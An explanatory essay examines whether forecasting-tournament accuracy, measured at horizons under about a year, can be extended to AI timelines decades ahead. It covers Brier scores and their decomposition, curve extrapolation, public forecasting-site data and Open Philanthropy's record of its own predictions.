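# Extrapolating short-horizon forecasting skill to decades-long AI forecasts

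## What do forecasting tournaments measure, and why extend the result to AI?

A forecasting tournament is a competition in which people state probabilities for events that have not happened yet, and the organisers rank them by a fixed scoring rule once the outcomes are in. The format is fairly new. As *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes it, participants make repeated forecasts for many events over a set period, and objective scores decide who wins. Tournaments held since 2011 have shown that some people forecast political and economic events better than others, and go on doing so, at horizons of a few months to a year or so. (The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and the date on which its outcome becomes known.)

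People who want forecasts about AI often care about horizons of 10 to 30 years. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, studied the problem for Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker whose staff write down long-range forecasts as part of their work on grants. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* gives a broader reason to care about long horizons: many of the questions that matter most to the effective altruism community, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, will take a long time to settle. The ideal study would collect many long-range forecasts now and score them later, but Muehlhauser points out that each such experiment takes at least ten years to report. People use the short-range record because it already exists.

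### A tournament question

On 21 February 2012 the organisers of one forecasting tournament opened this question to participants: "Will there be a significant outbreak of H5N1 in China in 2012?" H5N1 is a strain of bird flu, and the organisers defined "significant" as at least 20 infected people and five casualties. The question was due to close on 30 December, though an outbreak would have closed it on the day it happened. Until then participants could enter a probability and revise it as often as they liked. A person's record on one question is therefore a series of probabilities, and the last ones have a much shorter horizon than the first.

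Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed 199 such questions asked over two years. One asked whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt within a two-month window, and another asked who would win Taiwan's presidential election. The questions stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 109.

The tournament was part of a four-year programme, from 2011 to 2015, run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA chose the questions, and five university-based teams competed to answer them. The Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania, won. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the project's best methods for combining many people's forecasts put it on the right side of 50/50 on 86.2% of all daily forecasts. After the first year,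 the project put its top 2% of forecasters into five elite teams. These people, and others selected for top accuracy in later tournaments of the same kind, are the superforecasters. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock, the psychologist who helped lead the project, credits its success to selecting the right people, training them in probabilistic reasoning, getting them to work well in teams, and aggregating their answers with better algorithms. IARPA (2017) released millions of forecasts to the public, and *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) used 888,328 of them. But the horizons were short. Muehlhauser estimates, from a graph in an early draft of that study, that most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead.

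### Scoring a probability

The standard measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over questions, and lower is better. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who says 90%, which scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25.

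Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while saying 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better.

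Many Good Judgment Project papers add up the squared gaps for every possible answer, including both "yes" and "no", so their scores run from 0 to 2. On that scale, Mellers and colleagues found that their participants averaged 0.30, compared with 0.53 for spreading probability evenly over the options. Readers who compare 0.30 with a score on the 0-to-1 scale will think the forecasters were much less accurate than they were.

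A single average hides different ways of being good or bad. Take an invented forecaster who answers 100 questions, with these results:

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 10% | 80 | 8 | 10% |

The forecaster's Brier score is 0.122. Twenty of the 100 events happened, so the base rate (how often events of this kind happen in the period) is 20%. The score splits exactly into three parts:

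Brier = CAL + UNC − RES

- CAL measures calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It is the average squared gap between the two, weighted by the number of questions: 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.6)² + 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.1)² = 0.002. Zero is perfect.

- UNC measures the uncertainty in the questions themselves, which no forecaster controls. It equals the base rate times one minus the base rate: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. It peaks when half the events happen and shrinks towards zero when nearly all or nearly none do.

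- RES measures discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. It is the average squared distance of the observed frequencies from the base rate: 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.040. The label stands for "resolution", a word forecasters also use for the settling of a question.

The sum is 0.002 + 0.16 − 0.040 = 0.122, as it should be. For a real case, Tetlock and colleagues report 0.002 + 0.078 − 0.046 = 0.034 for a group of nuclear-proliferation specialists.

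A score of 0.122 can only be judged against a benchmark. On these 100 questions, always saying 50% would score 0.25, always saying "it won't happen" would score 0.20, and always giving the 20% base rate would score 0.16. The skill score expresses the comparison as a percentage. It is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the benchmark's. Our forecaster's skill is 51% against always saying 50%, 39% against always saying "no" and 24% against the base rate. So a claim that somebody did "no better than chance" means little unless we know which benchmark represents chance. The base rate is hard to beat because it usually comes from the scored data itself. As Tetlock and colleagues remark of their own benchmark, no observer at the time could have known how often things were going to happen.

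Another measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), captures only discrimination. It is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting half. The forecaster in the table has an AUC of 0.75, while someone with no ability to tell the two groups apart would get 0.5. AUC comes from signal detection theory. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with Bayesian Signal Detection Models* (Steyvers, Wallsten and colleagues, 2014) recommends this theory because it separates the ability to distinguish events from non-events from the way a person uses the probability scale. But this also means that AUC ignores calibration. If our forecaster had halved every number, saying 35% and 5%, the AUC would still be 0.75, though the calibration would be much worse. The Good Judgment Project's graph of accuracy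 against horizon uses AUC, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities were too high or too low.

### From an AI timeline to a yes-or-no question

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some level of ability, so it depends on how that level is defined. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament on existential risk with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar reports, in a post written jointly with the institute, that a survey after the tournament defined "transformative AI" as any scenario in which world output in a year exceeds 115% of the highest output in any earlier full year. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as, roughly, cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. A forecaster could reasonably hold quite different timelines for the two.

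A distribution over dates is awkward to score directly, so researchers usually cut it into cumulative questions, which ask whether the event will happen at any time before a given date. Here is an invented timeline, from a forecaster in 2026, with the Brier score that each answer would eventually earn:

| Will it happen by the end of… | Forecast | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030? | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
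| 2035? | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 2046? | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2075? | 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 |

Each row has the form of a tournament question, but we can't learn anything about this forecaster from the third row alone. It uses the median year, which is the figure news reports tend to quote. By definition, the forecaster puts 50% on arrival by that year, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. The rows also all depend on the same event. If the technology arrives in 2033, the questions for 2035, 2046 and 2075 all resolve "yes" on the same day. Splitting the timeline into twenty dates instead of four would produce more scores without adding another event.

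Tournaments therefore differ from long-range AI forecasting both in how soon questions resolve and in how many there are. *An IRT forecasting model* notes that a single outcome cannot falsify a probability forecast. It can only favour one forecaster over another, and often only slightly. Suppose one person puts 50% on arrival by 2035 and another puts 10% on it, and 2035 passes without the event. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.01, a large gap in the second person's favour. But the second person gave the outcome only 1.8 times the probability that the first did (90% against 50%), so an onlooker who began with even odds on which of them had the better model should now favour the second by only 1.8 to 1. Ten independent questions that each shifted the odds by that factor would take them past 350 to 1.

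Tournaments offer that kind of repetition. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, when participants had tried about 15 each. The gap between the groups averaged more than half a standard deviation over the rest of the two years. Getting the same evidence at a twenty-year horizon would require forecasts on a similar number of largely separate events, and a twenty-year wait for the outcomes.

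### Level and ranking

When people cite superforecasters in support of a claim about AI in the 2040s, they are usually making one of two inferences, and often both without noticing. One is about how accurate anyone's twenty-year forecasts will be, and the other is about whose twenty-year forecasts deserve more trust. Either inference can fail while the other holds. Suppose two people have skill scores against the base rate of 50% and 20% at three months. If they score 4% and 1% at twenty years, the better short-range forecaster's timeline is still the one to use, but nobody should rely on it much, because little skill remains. If they both score 30% at twenty years, long-range forecasting works well, but their short-range records don't help us choose between them.

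Level is hard to compare across horizons because the questions change along with the waiting time. Muehlhauser observes that people who forecast data-rich subjects such as sport or the weather may have better Brier scores than people who forecast rare disasters, without being better forecasters. Long-range questions often concern rare changes, and rarity improves the raw score. If the base rate is 5%, someone who always says 5% scores about 0.048, far better than the 0.122 of our invented forecaster, who had some knowledge. Comparing level fairly requires a benchmark at each horizon. For a technology that has never existed, it is unclear what the base rate would be.

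Comparing forecasters is easier when they all answer the same questions. Otherwise, researchers have to adjust for difficulty. Mellers and colleagues did this by standardising scores within each question, which shows who did better than whom but deliberately discards how well the group did overall. *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, by Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, develops statistical models for the harder case in which forecasters answer different questions at different times. The steady differences in the tournament data therefore mainly show how forecasters rank against one another. Judging how well they forecast overall requires a separate comparison with a benchmark.

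Ranking can matter even where discrimination has gone completely. Suppose our forecaster's 70s and 10s bore no relation to events, so that 20% of each group happened anyway. The Brier score would rise to 0.218, while a person who admitted ignorance and stated the base rate throughout would score 0.16. Neither can tell which events will happen, but one of them knows it. If superforecasters carry that kind of restraint over to distant questions, they could out-score bolder experts while having no special insight into the future. (Restraint is harder to define where no base rate exists, which is likely the situation with AGI.)

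In the FRI tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction, or cut the population below 5,000, by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. Knowing which group is more accurate would help a reader choose between these estimates, but not decide how much to rely on either. Hadshar notes that superforecasters have a history of accuracy, mainly on short-range geopolitical and economic questions, and that there is limited evidence that this accuracy extends to long-range forecasts or to technical fields like AI. It could extend to one and not the other, since a forecaster could be accurate about national borders over twenty years and still be poor at judging technology over two.

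## What happens when a tournament accuracy curve is extended to twenty years?

The Good Judgment Project measured forecasting accuracy at different horizons, and its superforecasters did well even a year ahead. Extending its accuracy curve is an obvious way to apply tournament results to AI timelines, but the data stop at about a year. The result at twenty years therefore depends almost entirely on how one assumes accuracy changes over the remaining nineteen years.

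### The Year 4 chart

The project's fourth annual report to IARPA, "Exploring the Optimal Forecasting Frontier", is unpublished, but Muehlhauser got permission to reproduce one of its charts in a footnote. The chart plots AUC against the number of days left before a question closed, for yes-or-no forecasts from the second, third and fourth years of the tournament.

About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters performed roughly at chance (an AUC of 0.5), while superforecasters did substantially better. Just before closing, both groups were nearly always right. Superforecasters were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125 days. Muehlhauser says we can't know how quickly their accuracy would have fallen on questions with much longer horizons, but that an extrapolation of the chart is at least compatible with "fairly slowly".

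That is a cautious claim, and the right-hand end of the chart may be weaker evidence than it looks. The questions that Mellers and colleagues analysed stayed open for 109 days on average. If the chart's questions were similar, only a few long-running ones contribute to the 375-day point, and many more contribute to the 125-day point. The two points would then differ in their questions as well as their horizons. If the long-running questions were easier, the superforecasters' curve could have stayed level even if their accuracy on equally hard questions fell with horizon.

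### Fitting a curve to two points

Even without such problems, the chart could not determine accuracy at twenty years. A hypothetical forecaster might have an AUC of 0.85 at four months and 0.83 at twelve, or 0.35 and 0.33 above chance. Two simple curves pass exactly through both points.

An exponentially decaying curve shrinks by the same proportion over equal periods. Here the margin above chance shrinks to 94.3% of its previous value (0.33/0.35) every eight months. The nineteen years from year one to year twenty contain 28.5 such periods, so the margin at twenty years is 0.33 × 0.943^28.5, or about 0.06, which gives an AUC of 0.56.

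Under a power law, the margin shrinks by the same share each time the horizon is *multiplied* by a given factor. Going from four months to twelve triples the horizon and again leaves 94.3% of the margin. Going from one year to twenty takes only 2.73 more triplings, so the margin at twenty years is 0.33 × 0.943^2.73, or about 0.28, and the AUC is 0.78.

The gap matters in practice, since 0.78 would be useful discrimination and 0.56 is only a little better than a coin toss. A small change in the data also moves both answers:

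| AUC at 4 months | AUC at 12 months | AUC at 20 years, exponential | AUC at 20 years, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

More measurements within the first year would hardly help, because the two curves in the first row differ by only 0.003 at eight months. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.83 measured on 500 independent questions, 100 of which resolve "yes", has a standard error of about 0.026. This error is about nine times the gap between the curves at eight months, and nearly as large as the difference between the two rows at twelve months. By five years the curves reach 0.73 and 0.80, so forecasts several years ahead would be much more informative than additional short ones.

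The extrapolation depends on a small decline in accuracy that Muehlhauser's phrase "roughly as accurate" doesn't rule out. If we took the phrase to mean exactly as accurate, both curves would be flat, and superforecasters would forecast as well twenty years ahead as four months ahead, which hardly anyone would believe.

The curve could also be log-logistic, the form used in one projection to 100 years. One year of data also cannot rule out that accuracy holds steady for several years and then drops sharply, for example if forecasts rely on an institution or a trend that eventually breaks down.

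### When the question itself gets easier

Part of the slope in the curves above may come from the form of the questions rather than from forecasters' skill. One reader of Muehlhauser's post recalled that some of the project's questions asked whether an event would happen by a given date, and closed around that date. The H5N1 question was of this kind. A forecaster answering such a question a year before the deadline has to predict the whole year. By the final month, eleven of those months have passed, and it is much easier to know what happened in them than to predict what will happen in the month that remains.

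The reader's example was an earthquake that is equally likely every day. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) similarly bases most earthquake probabilities on the average rate of historical events, and assumes that this rate stays constant when converting it into a probability for a window of years. If the daily chance is *p*, the chance of no earthquake in a year is (1 − *p*)^365. Each day that passes without an earthquake reduces the exponent by one.

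Suppose a forecaster answers the same question about many separate regions, each with a daily earthquake chance *p* of 0.1%. The forecaster knows *p* and hears about each earthquake when it happens, but has no other information. Each question stays open for the full year, and the forecaster raises the forecast for a region to 100% once an earthquake has occurred there.

| Days left | Forecast if no earthquake so far | AUC over all the questions |
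|---|---|---|
| 365 | 31% | 0.50 |
| 180 | 16% | 0.78 |
| 90 | 9% | 0.89 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.97 |

The AUC climbs from chance to near perfection as the horizon shortens, though the forecaster never gets better at foreseeing earthquakes. The near future is no easier to predict than the distant future in this example, but someone who plotted the last column might conclude that it is, because the curve would fall steeply with horizon. If the question were instead about an earthquake in one particular 30-day period, the forecaster would say 3% whether that period began tomorrow or in eleven months, and the AUC would be 0.50 both times.

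Questions that close as soon as the event happens, as the H5N1 question would have, can distort the curve further. Suppose one question closes on day 200 because of an earthquake, and another closes on day 365 without one. A hundred days before the first question closed, on day 100, the forecaster gave a 23% chance of an earthquake in the remaining 265 days. A hundred days before the second closed, on day 265, the forecaster gave a 10% chance for the remaining 100 days. The question with the earthquake gets the higher forecast in every such pair, because it always closes earlier. If we line up the forecasts by days before closing, the AUC is therefore 1, even though the forecaster cannot tell one region from another.

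Muehlhauser's footnote does not explain how the project handled early closings, so the size of this effect in the Year 4 chart is unclear. Ordinary forecasters scored near chance at 375 days, which suggests that the effect wasn't overwhelming there, at least for them.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of ways to combine human and machine judgments, kept only forecasts made at least seven days before resolution, because certainty is likely to rise as the date approaches. This removes the easiest forecasts, but in the earthquake example, the AUC of the remaining forecasts would still climb from 0.50 to 0.99.

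The shrinking window could bias an extrapolation to AI timelines in either direction. It may cause some of the decline in a tournament curve, and projecting that part forward would be too pessimistic about foresight. But it may also inflate the short-range scores that the projection starts from. Someone who forecasts in 2026 whether AGI will arrive by 2046 has the whole window ahead, so the most relevant tournament evidence is accuracy on newly opened questions with windows of different lengths. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters, comes closer to this design. It collects forecasts on the same dataset questions at eight set horizons, although only those at 7, 30, 90 and 180 days had resolved when the paper appeared.

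### Which questions count?

Ted Sanders, who spent years trading in prediction markets, replied to Muehlhauser with a broader objection. He argued that the question of how well people can predict the future has no answer until someone specifies which facts about the future they mean. He would put more than 99.99% on the Sun existing in ten years, but has no idea how a coin flipped in ten years will land. At every horizon, accuracy would be high on questions like the first and low on questions like the second. On his view, the slope of the Year 4 chart mostly reflects the limited set of questions in it. If those questions concerned uncertain near-term geopolitics, the chart records how fast news about them reached the forecasters.

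I think Sanders is right about the chart, but he went further and said that an unbiased overall answer would require listing and weighting all possible facts about the future, which is impossible.

Other readers thought he had given up too early. One proposed sorting questions into domains and studying how predictable each domain is. This model would be crude, but it could still be much better than none and could improve over time. Another pointed out that we care about only a small subset of possible statements, so we could have calibrated forecasters try those and measure their discrimination. A third suggested asking superforecasters to predict which classes of question they would do well on, and looking for simple features that separate predictable long-range questions from unpredictable ones.

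The third reader also explained why a pooled accuracy curve should be expected to fall. Some features of the world are very sensitive to small disturbances, while others settle into stable patterns, and more of these features become unpredictable as the horizon grows.

Suppose a tournament has two equally common types of question. Forecasters start with an AUC of 0.90 on both, which is 0.40 above chance, but that margin halves every year on one type and every twenty years on the other. Averaged over the two types, the AUC is 0.86 at four months and 0.79 at twelve. An exponential curve through those averages gives 0.50 at twenty years, and a power law gives 0.67. The true average is 0.60, with forecasters at 0.50 on the first type and 0.70 on the second. Someone with a particular twenty-year question needs to know which type it resembles, and the pooled curve doesn't show that.

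Party control in established democracies changes regularly and is hard to predict even one or two elections ahead. Some of Open Philanthropy's grants, by contrast, depend largely on stable long-run trends continuing. A record of election forecasts might be weak evidence of how well or badly someone would forecast such trends. Open Philanthropy's other grant forecasts often concern events with no clear base rate, and sometimes events that have never happened, which makes them more like forecasts of AGI.

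Sorting questions by type is feasible, but the data are thin so far. *ForecastBench* reports superforecasters' Brier scores by category, including 0.066 on arts and recreation and 0.141 on environment and energy. The first score comes from only eight questions, and the gap may partly reflect differences in how rare the events were.

Even for a fixed set of questions, the slope also depends on who is forecasting. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* asks whether the best humans are already near a fundamental limit on the predictability of world events, or whether AI systems will go far beyond them. If AI systems did go far beyond them on the same questions, part of the decline in superforecasters' accuracy at longer horizons would reflect missing skill. If AI systems levelled off near the human score, that would suggest the decline has more to do with the questions themselves.

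### Several years of public forecasts

Tournament data end at about a year, but two public websites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, have forecasts that reach further. Both let hobbyists post probabilities and build a track record. Administrators or moderators resolve Metaculus questions under written criteria, while any user can resolve any question on PredictionBook.

niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, tried to find the horizon at which forecasts on these sites become as bad as chance, here the 0.25 of always saying 50%. niplav fitted two curves that level off at 0.25, one logistic (S-shaped) and one exponential, and counted a score of 0.24 as having reached chance. For the public Metaculus data, with forecasts up to 3.8 years ahead, the logistic curve got there at about 3.6 years and the exponential at about 75 days. The two fitted the observed scores almost equally well, with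 mean squared errors of 0.031 and 0.035.

Metaculus later gave niplav access to a fuller data set, with 228,872 forecasts on 916 questions. The logistic estimate fell to 638 days and the exponential estimate rose to 111 days. On PredictionBook the two estimates differed even more, at 18 years and less than a day. The problem in the invented AUC example therefore also arises with real data, here even for estimates within the range of the forecasts. Both curves also reach chance by construction, so the fits can estimate when accuracy reaches chance but not whether it does. niplav preferred the logistic curve, because forecasts made 100 days ahead are clearly better than chance, but warned readers not to put much trust in the numbers.

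Charles Dillon, who wrote *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* as a volunteer for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, grouped 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts by horizon. Scores improved as the horizon grew:

| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
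| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Dillon's preferred explanation for the better scores at longer horizons is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group reverses when the groups are pooled. niplav found that, on a given question, later forecasts were generally more accurate than earlier ones. Yet PredictionBook questions with longer lifetimes received slightly better forecasts overall, probably because people had chosen easier questions, so the scores don't show that people predict five years ahead better than five months ahead. The last column of Dillon's table, which depends only on how extreme the stated probabilities were, fits this account. It falls with horizon, so people gave more confident answers to the long questions. On Metaculus, where Dillon used the community's combined forecast on 798 questions, scores were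 worse at the longest horizons (0.169) than at horizons under a year (0.151).

On both sites, though, events happened less often than forecasters expected, and the gap seemed to widen at longer horizons. Dillon suggests that people may neglect base rates and hesitate to give a very low probability to something that sounds plausible and has years to happen. If the same bias affects AI timelines, it would make people expect milestones too soon.

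It is tempting to turn this into a correction. Dillon tried one on PredictionBook, using people with at least 25 forecasts. He fitted a straight line to half of the data and tested it on the other half. For horizons over five years, the line was:

corrected probability = 0.859 × stated probability − 0.109

This correction turns 60% into 41%, which might be reasonable, but it turns 10% into −2%. Any stated probability below about 13% becomes negative. The corrected forecasts for horizons over a year did not look especially well calibrated on the test data either. Dillon treats the line only as a rough indication of the direction in which people erred, and says his results are more useful as a warning about common mistakes than as a formula for adjusting long-range forecasts.

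The sample is also weaker than its size suggests. Just 76 people made 68% of the PredictionBook forecasts, and one person made 4,301 of them. Long-range forecasts can also fail together. Dillon expects that the pandemic affected many forecasts made in 2015 on a range of subjects, and changes in economic growth, technology or international relations could do the same. Hundreds of ten-year forecasts made in the same year may therefore amount to far fewer independent tests, and a correction fitted to them could mostly reflect what happened in that decade.

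## What did Open Philanthropy learn from past long-range forecasts?

People published long-range forecasts well before modern tournaments existed, and many of the dates they wrote about have passed. In principle, someone could score those forecasts instead of extrapolating from tournaments. Muehlhauser spent part of three years trying to do this for Open Philanthropy and found that he could learn very little from them.

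### The search

The project was under way by September 2016, when Muehlhauser published an early finding from it in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. In his 2019 account, he describes three attempts. He first looked for studies that had systematically scored a large collection of long-range forecasts, and found a few, all with serious limitations. He then gathered old forecasting exercises to score himself, but soon decided that the results probably wouldn't justify the effort. Finally, he commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts alone from Fye and colleagues, who had conducted one of the existing studies (Fye et al., 2013) and had been unusually open about their methods.

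The researchers registered their plan for the follow-up in advance and aimed for at least 400 checkable forecasts. Muehlhauser chose the source documents. He required authors who looked at least ten years ahead and tried to say which events were more likely, rather than sketching possible futures. He also preferred careful work for a demanding audience, such as a government agency. The sample should therefore have been better than a random selection of old predictions.

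The study's scoring was flawed. As Muehlhauser explains in the footnotes to Open Philanthropy's post, the researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would *first* happen. In 1975, a forecaster described the antennas that three deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The researchers marked this wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. A 1978 forecast put the employment rate of Canadian women at 55.2% in 1990. This was fairly close to the true figure of 58.5%, but the researchers counted it as a failure because the rate had reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, though he thinks others could rescore the collection with better methods.

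### Scoring an old forecast

Muehlhauser lists seven obstacles to learning from the historical record, starting with imprecise wording. A 1980 forecast predicted that world population would grow by 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. A scorer can compare this with the actual figure, though they must decide how close the forecast had to be. It is harder to score a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count, or one that outperformed people at chess. If chess is enough, the forecast came true when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it failed on a more demanding reading.

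If enough forecasts are like the second one, the success rate depends heavily on how generous the scorer is. But excluding them would leave mostly forecasts about things that governments already count, such as people, cars and power stations, and these may be easier to predict than a new kind of machine.

Forecasters can avoid some of this by naming a judge in advance. A Metaculus question about a claimed new energy source asked whether there would be "fairly convincing evidence" for it by the end of 2018. Two named people were to settle the question, and three physicists would vote if the two disagreed. But this is expensive, and over twenty years a judge may lose interest or die. It also can't help with a 1964 forecast made without a named judge.

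Even a precise forecast can be hard to score when records are missing. In 1967, a forecaster expected the United States to have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The researchers on the commissioned study found two sources to check this against, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted people from age 15. The researchers had to guess, so any error in the score could be theirs rather than the forecaster's. Long horizons make this problem worse because agencies may stop measuring a variable before the forecast comes due.

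### What a success rate leaves out

Even if a scorer gets past both problems and finds that half of someone's forecasts came true, the Brier score depends on how confident the forecaster was. It would be 0.25, with perfect calibration, if the forecaster had put 50% on each forecast, and 0.41, with terrible calibration, if they had put 90% on each. Most of the long-range exercises Muehlhauser saw either gave no degree of confidence or used words like "possibly" and "likely".

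Guessing the probability behind such words is risky. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, or 25%. A scorer who read "fair chance" as 60% would have overstated his forecast by 35 percentage points.

The lack of a benchmark is just as serious a problem, because anyone can build up an impressive record by predicting only safe things. The 1980 population forecast implies steady growth of about 1.8% a year, so a person who simply extended the recent growth rate might have done equally well. Comparing a set of forecasts with a simple extrapolation, or with a poll of educated people taken at the time, could show how hard the forecasts were, but such comparisons rarely exist. Random guessing can sometimes serve as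 the benchmark instead when a question has a fixed list of answers. For example, a random guess at whether a country's borders will expand, contract or stay the same is right a third of the time. But old reports rarely set out their forecasts that way, and Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random benchmarks in Fye and colleagues' study or its follow-up.

We can't trust good results without a benchmark, and weak incentives make bad results hard to trust too. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range forecasting exercises ever went back to check them. Forecasters seldom competed on the same questions, and some of those who did plan to check their forecasts chose a scoring rule that didn't reward honest probabilities. If their forecasts turned out badly, it could be because the distant future is hard to foresee, or just because the forecasters had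 little reason to try to be accurate.

Muehlhauser's sixth obstacle is the difficulty of telling what made past forecasts accurate. If panels of experts had outperformed single authors, for example, that might be because the panels worked on easier subjects or had more time and money. A randomised trial could separate these explanations, but very few studies have used one, so the record offers little guidance on which methods to copy.

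These obstacles would make success as well as failure hard to detect. Muehlhauser concluded that the historical exercises were hard to learn from, so people who cite his investigation as evidence that nobody can forecast ten years ahead are claiming more than he did.

### Tetlock's questions and a grantmaker's

The last obstacle is relevance, since even a well-run study may involve forecasts unlike the ones a reader cares about. To examine it, Muehlhauser used Tetlock's work, the closest he had found to a large, varied set of long-range forecasts without the other defects. The Good Judgment Project's questions were too short-range to help much, but in an earlier project, *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock had asked experts for probabilities at horizons of 1 to 25 years. They estimated, for example, how likely a country's defence spending was to rise, fall or stay about the same as a share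 of its total spending over ten years, and how likely a given state was to deploy a nuclear or biological weapon within ten or twenty-five years.

Even Tetlock's study had little long-range evidence. When he published his results in 2005, only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones had come due. His "long-term" results mostly covered three to five years. In March 2023, Muehlhauser added a note that Tetlock and colleagues had since published more of the long-range results.

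Open Philanthropy's forecasts differed from those Tetlock studied in ways that could make them less or more accurate. Tetlock chose his questions carefully, worded them so that nobody could dispute the outcome, and made sure that forecasters could start from a base rate. Grant investigators write their questions quickly while filling in a form, and often leave them vague because what matters most to a grant is very hard to state precisely. Muehlhauser thought this would tend to make Open Philanthropy's forecasts less accurate, other things being equal. But many of its staff had done hours of calibration training and had read Tetlock's findings, which were not available to his experts. Incentives were also mixed. Tetlock's experts knew that he would score them, but also that their scores would be anonymous. Open Philanthropy's staff put their names to forecasts that colleagues could see, though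 forecasting was a small part of their job.

### Open Philanthropy's own predictions

Muehlhauser ended by saying that Open Philanthropy would keep making long-range forecasts and eventually learn from its own record. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, staff began recording numerical probabilities in early 2016. A typical prediction was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by 1 January 2018.

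*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gave the first public results. By 16 March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready to score. They had marked 382 as true and 361 as false, and had set aside another 115, for example because the wording was too vague or checking would have taken too long. They had not yet assessed the other 487.

The table groups the 743 scored predictions by stated probability. Each band includes its upper limit, so a prediction of exactly 50% falls in the 40–50% band.

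| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

The average Brier score was 0.217. About half of the events happened, so always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.25, and the skill score against that benchmark is 13%. *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), a set of slides for a workshop in June, splits the score into the three parts described earlier: 0.004 for calibration, plus 0.250 for uncertainty, minus 0.037 for discrimination. The calibration is good. Discrimination was well short of its maximum of 0.250, but the counts in the table give an AUC of about 0.71, which is clearly better than chance.

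Muehlhauser attributes the difference to the fact that people can become well calibrated through training and reflecting on how little they know, whereas discrimination requires researching each question. Staff usually spent seconds or minutes on a prediction, and Prieto wasn't sure that spending longer would be worth it.

The errors lean towards overconfidence. Prieto first singled out the predictions above 90%, but there were only eight of them. A reader commenting on the forum version of the post pointed out that several other probability bands also erred towards overconfidence, and that many small errors could add up. Prieto then fitted a straight line to the ten bands. Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1, and overconfidence gives a lower slope. The 95% interval for the slope was 0.772 to 0.996, which only just excludes 1, and the method gave the band with eight predictions as much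 weight as the band with 151.

### Accuracy by horizon

About half of all 2,850 predictions looked two years ahead or less, and 13% looked at least four years ahead. Prieto found no clear relationship between horizon and accuracy. This result may be less encouraging for long-range forecasting than it looks, because the staff chose their own questions. Prieto suggests they may have avoided distant questions that looked hopeless, much as PredictionBook users seem to have done.

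He also points out that the difficulty of some of these questions may depend more on the number and complexity of the steps involved than on the number of years. If a grant pays for research, a prediction about its findings can't resolve until the researchers finish. A two-year delay lengthens the horizon without making the findings harder to predict.

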